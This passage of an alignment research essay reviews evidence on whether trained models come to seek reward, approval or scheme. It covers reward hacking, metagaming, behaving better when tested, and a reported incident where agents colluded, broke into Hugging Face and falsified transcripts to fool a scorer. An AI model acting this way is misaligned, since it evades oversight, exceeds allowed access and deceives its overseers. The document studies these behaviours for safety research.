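*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco and colleagues (2022) reports the coin experiment that Davis cites. The agent learned to go right rather than find the coin, until a few training levels had the coin elsewhere. A prior that gives every goal equal weight doesn't predict that so few levels would correct this. The other priors all fit the result, because "go right" is probably shorter, faster to compute and larger in volume than "find the coin". The experiment can't test approval-seeking, since the agent had no raters to model.

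Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran a test closer to the human simulator case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. A student model that perfectly simulated this supervisor would have reproduced its errors and scored no higher. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between its supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It closed much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer. Larger students also agreed less often with their supervisor's mistakes.

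These results are evidence against a prior that strongly favors imitating any supervisor over doing the task. They don't show whether description length or speed matters more, because for a large model that already knows the task, the truth might be both shorter to specify and faster to compute. They may also understate how readily a model would imitate human raters. GPT-4's pretraining data contained an enormous amount of human error and probably very little text written by a model like GPT-2, so a human's mistakes should take fewer bits to represent. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate.

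In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues built models that had to represent both the truth and a speaker's belief, by training each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They then trained simple classifiers called probes to read the correct answer from the network's internal activity on Alice's questions. The probes often still found the correct answer on Bob's questions, even though the model's output was wrong. This supports the assumption that a direct translator can look up what the network has already computed. The experiment doesn't show which goal training would produce, because the models were trained to give both truthful answers and Bob's answers.

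### When cheating is evidence of a goal

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is calculated. It looks like reward-seeking, but a model can do it without having reward as a goal. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race, presumably without any concept of a score. A coding model that always marks difficult tests as "skip" may likewise have learned only that habit.

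Redwood Research suggests keeping some high-quality checks out of training and using them to find cheating. Such checks can show that a model's motives are not the intended ones, but a schemer would also cheat if training might otherwise change it. A model that seeks approval could also cheat if the same trick would have fooled a human rater.

Misbehaviour that spreads beyond the rewarded cheat is stronger evidence that training changed more than a habit. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that rewarding a model for hacks in production coding environments could make it misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling the model to misbehave during training, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduces this effect. A prior over goals doesn't obviously explain the reduction, since the instruction changes neither the hack nor its reward. The instruction may change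 what the model infers about its own character from being rewarded. The broader misbehaviour is therefore not evidence that the model came to value reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker's behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training models on invented documents instead of just stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may treat that statement as a trap. In one such trial, a model chose what users wanted because it thought graders would reward that choice.

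The first version of the test changed beliefs about only one party at a time, and it failed. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents claiming that EU law requires a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. A model with the intended goal could similarly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

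The working version puts two parties in conflict:

1. Write documents in which the grader rewards one style, such as building a list in a single expression, while users prefer the opposite style, such as a loop.
2. Write a second set in which the preferences are reversed.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how an AI behaves.
4. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks and count how often each uses the first style.

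If *R*(*G*, *U*) is the rate of the first style when the grader wants *G* and users want *U*, the gap is

*R*(first, second) − *R*(second, first)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues usually compare log-odds instead of rates, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

The method was tested on three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right party in most comparisons. The main exception was the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, so this copy's training had to overcome that preference.

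They also tested two models that had learned to edit unit tests when Redwood Research trained them with rewards for passing those tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gap is hard to explain by that habit alone. Similar training also changed the measured tendency by very different amounts in the two models, which a single ranking of goals would not capture.

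### A production training run

The same method provides the most direct evidence from a production model. Højmark and colleagues applied it to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, taken during the reinforcement learning that made the model more capable and before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions of conflict. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the reinforcement learning, whichever party opposed the grader. The gap between two parties changed much less when neither was the grader. The increase was uneven, and on one set of tasks the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

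The next experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task but OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
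|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. These are odds of a behaviour, so they don't convert directly into odds that the model has a given goal. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader wanted completion, which suggests that it already assumed this by default.

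The increase counts against the simplest Bayesian account, in which all three goals fit the data equally well and a fixed prior determines their odds, because those odds would not change during training. Predictable errors in the rewards would explain the trend, because each one favours reward over the intended value. A difference in volume would also explain it, because under the free energy formula a goal that needs less precise weights has a growing advantage even without errors. A third possibility is that reasoning about graders carries over between tasks better than task-specific skills do, as *Physics of RL* assumes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, since it followed a single run and didn't vary the rewards or the number of environments.

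Højmark and colleagues also checked whether the gap grew only because the later checkpoint remembered the documents better. That checkpoint did mention the documents more often, but the gap still grew when they counted only answers that recalled the preferences correctly. This check is weak for the early checkpoint, because it kept at most 1.1% of that checkpoint's answers on the ten tasks they had added.

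Even a large gap doesn't show whether a model seeks reward or approval, since Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both. A schemer that wants a good score for some other purpose would produce the same gap.

### Reasoning about graders

Models trained to reason in writing sometimes mention graders without being prompted. In March 2026, OpenAI published an analysis by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of the same o3 run. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is in. Metagaming became more common during training, both on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. An earlier study of anti-scheming training, published by OpenAI and Apollo Research in September 2025, found that the share of alignment-test answers in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%,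 although this stretch of training contained no alignment tasks.

Longer reasoning doesn't account for the increase. In a scenario where the model is under pressure to falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. Højmark and colleagues similarly found that later checkpoints sided with the grader more often even among answers of similar length. A penalty on the total number of tokens may therefore discourage reward-seeking less than expected from the speed argument, since a few sentences about the grader can replace other reasoning. Neither study imposed such a penalty, so neither tested a speed prior directly.

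A model can also reason about a grader without wanting its approval. It might consider what hidden tests will check because it wants its code to work. OpenAI found no clear change over training in the rate of misaligned actions in a survey about seeking power, although the model increasingly wrote about oversight and reward. Successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical essay, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

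A model's behaviour when its beliefs change is better evidence. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert misbehaviour, while adding that awareness reduced it. A model that pursued only the intended goal would behave the same either way, whereas approval-seekers, reward-seekers and schemers would all behave better when they believed they were being tested.

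It is hard to interpret the absence of such reasoning. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, metagaming in the log scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In another scenario, where a high test score would prevent the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

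Models sometimes reason about graders without writing that reasoning down. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of this in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. A limit on depth therefore doesn't prevent a network from recognising that something is grading it and acting accordingly. Such a limit could still prevent a long plan from developing within a single pass, but these results don't test that.

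### Giving the intended goal a head start

Developers can try to change the prior by teaching a model its intended character before rewards reinforce different behavior. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained it on documents about a set of rules, then on answers that followed the rules, and finally with rewards for following them. The rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. After this training, they rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

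One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests had risen from 8% to 82%, while the models with character training had reached only 60%. After 120 steps, their rates were about the same as the original model's. When Khursheed and colleagues also kept rewarding models for following the rules on other prompts, the rate was still 65% after 120 steps.

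This resembles a prior advantage that contrary data gradually overcomes, as in the example with rater errors. Character training without the rule about avoiding harm slowed the change by about as much, so the advantage didn't come specifically from a preference for avoiding harm. Giving the model different reasons for the rules also made little difference, which counts against the hope that a single underlying value would protect all of them. But the experiment used one small model, and larger models might connect rules with reasons more reliably.

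In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with character training first argued that their rules didn't apply. After the same training, the original model argued this way in 34% of its harmful answers. One character-trained model described a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". The rules still influenced these models' reasoning but no longer stopped them from giving harmful answers. A model with a single new goal of maximising its score would have little need for such excuses, so a mixture of motives seems more likely.

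Character training also failed to prevent cheating in coding environments that rewarded it. The models still cheated less than the original on short written tasks that looked quite different from the training environments. The intended motives therefore lasted longest in contexts where training had not rewarded cheating, which fits a collection of context-specific habits better than one goal that applies everywhere.

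### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. To pass the test, an agent had to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some tasks had been made impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

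Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate any flag. Submitting a calculated flag would have earned a perfect score, but they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags they hadn't obtained in the intended way, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive this imaginary check. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

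The agents' behaviour is strong evidence that they had not learned the intended goal, because many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. It also distinguishes seeking a high score from seeking human approval better than most experiments do. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified records of what an agent had done. Whenever METR saw agents explain why they wanted to tamper with their transcripts, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. An agent that mainly wanted human approval would have had reason to worry about what its developers would think of the attack.

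Wanting only a high score for themselves doesn't explain everything the agents did, though. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. Many of these had little to lose, because they were running out of budget or believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag. Others seem to have been willing to help regardless, and one called it altruistic to leave information for its peers after its own run had ended. Another removed a similar device before submitting, because it estimated a risk of more than 10% to its own result. This looks more like a mixture of wanting to pass and wanting to help other agents than a single goal.

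METR didn't investigate how training had produced this behaviour, so the incident isn't evidence for one prior over another. But it shows that a model can act on a mistaken belief about a scorer for days, even when doing so lowers its actual score.

### Telling a reward-seeker from a schemer

Reward-seekers and schemers differ in what they would give up for a high score. Redwood Research proposes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects developers to then refuse to deploy it. A schemer should leave its reward unchanged, because being deployed matters more to its plan. An approval-seeker also has little reason to change its reward.

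The test depends on the AI believing the offer. It might reasonably suspect that developers will interrupt the attempt and train against it. If developers do this repeatedly, they may only teach reward-seekers to distrust such offers, and later tests will then fail to detect them.

In another test, a model monitors a copy of itself. A reward-seeking monitor should report the copy's misbehaviour, since a correct report earns a reward and protecting the copy earns nothing. A schemer may stay silent if the copy's success would serve their shared goal. But a model with the intended goal would also report the copy, so distinguishing it from a reward-seeker still requires a test in which the truthful answer scores lower. The monitoring test also stops working once the copy can misbehave in ways that developers couldn't recognise, because a reward-seeking monitor would then expect no reward for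 a report.

Redwood Research describes another kind of AI that both tests might miss, one that wants to keep its influence over future behaviour for its own sake. Like a schemer, it would give up a high score to be deployed, but it would have no further plan. Training against visible reward-seeking might favour this motive, so passing an honest test after such training is much weaker evidence of good motives than passing it before.

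### Varying one prior at a time

None of these experiments varied the number of layers alone. Burns and colleagues varied the size of the student, but a larger language model usually has more layers, more parameters and a better world model. Their result can't show which of these made the student less likely to copy errors.

An experiment on the coding assistant could isolate the effect of time more easily. Researchers would train several copies of one checkpoint on questions where the rater's verdict is always correct. They would tell half of the copies that the rater runs the code and the other half that the rater only skims the answer. Within each half, they would subtract a little reward for every token of reasoning in some runs but not in others. They would then test all the copies on bugs that the rater would miss.

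If time matters, truthful answers should be more common among the copies with a careful rater, and the penalty should widen the difference. If the same goal is most common in all four groups, its advantage probably comes from something else, such as a shorter description or a larger volume. Repeating each condition with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance. Experimenters would also have to check that every copy can find the bugs, since a model that misses a bug and a model that hides it give the same answer.

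Depth is harder to isolate because two networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers must be pretrained separately and may end up with different world models. If the deeper network matched the rater's judgment more often, the cause could be its greater capacity for hidden reasoning or a better model of the rater.
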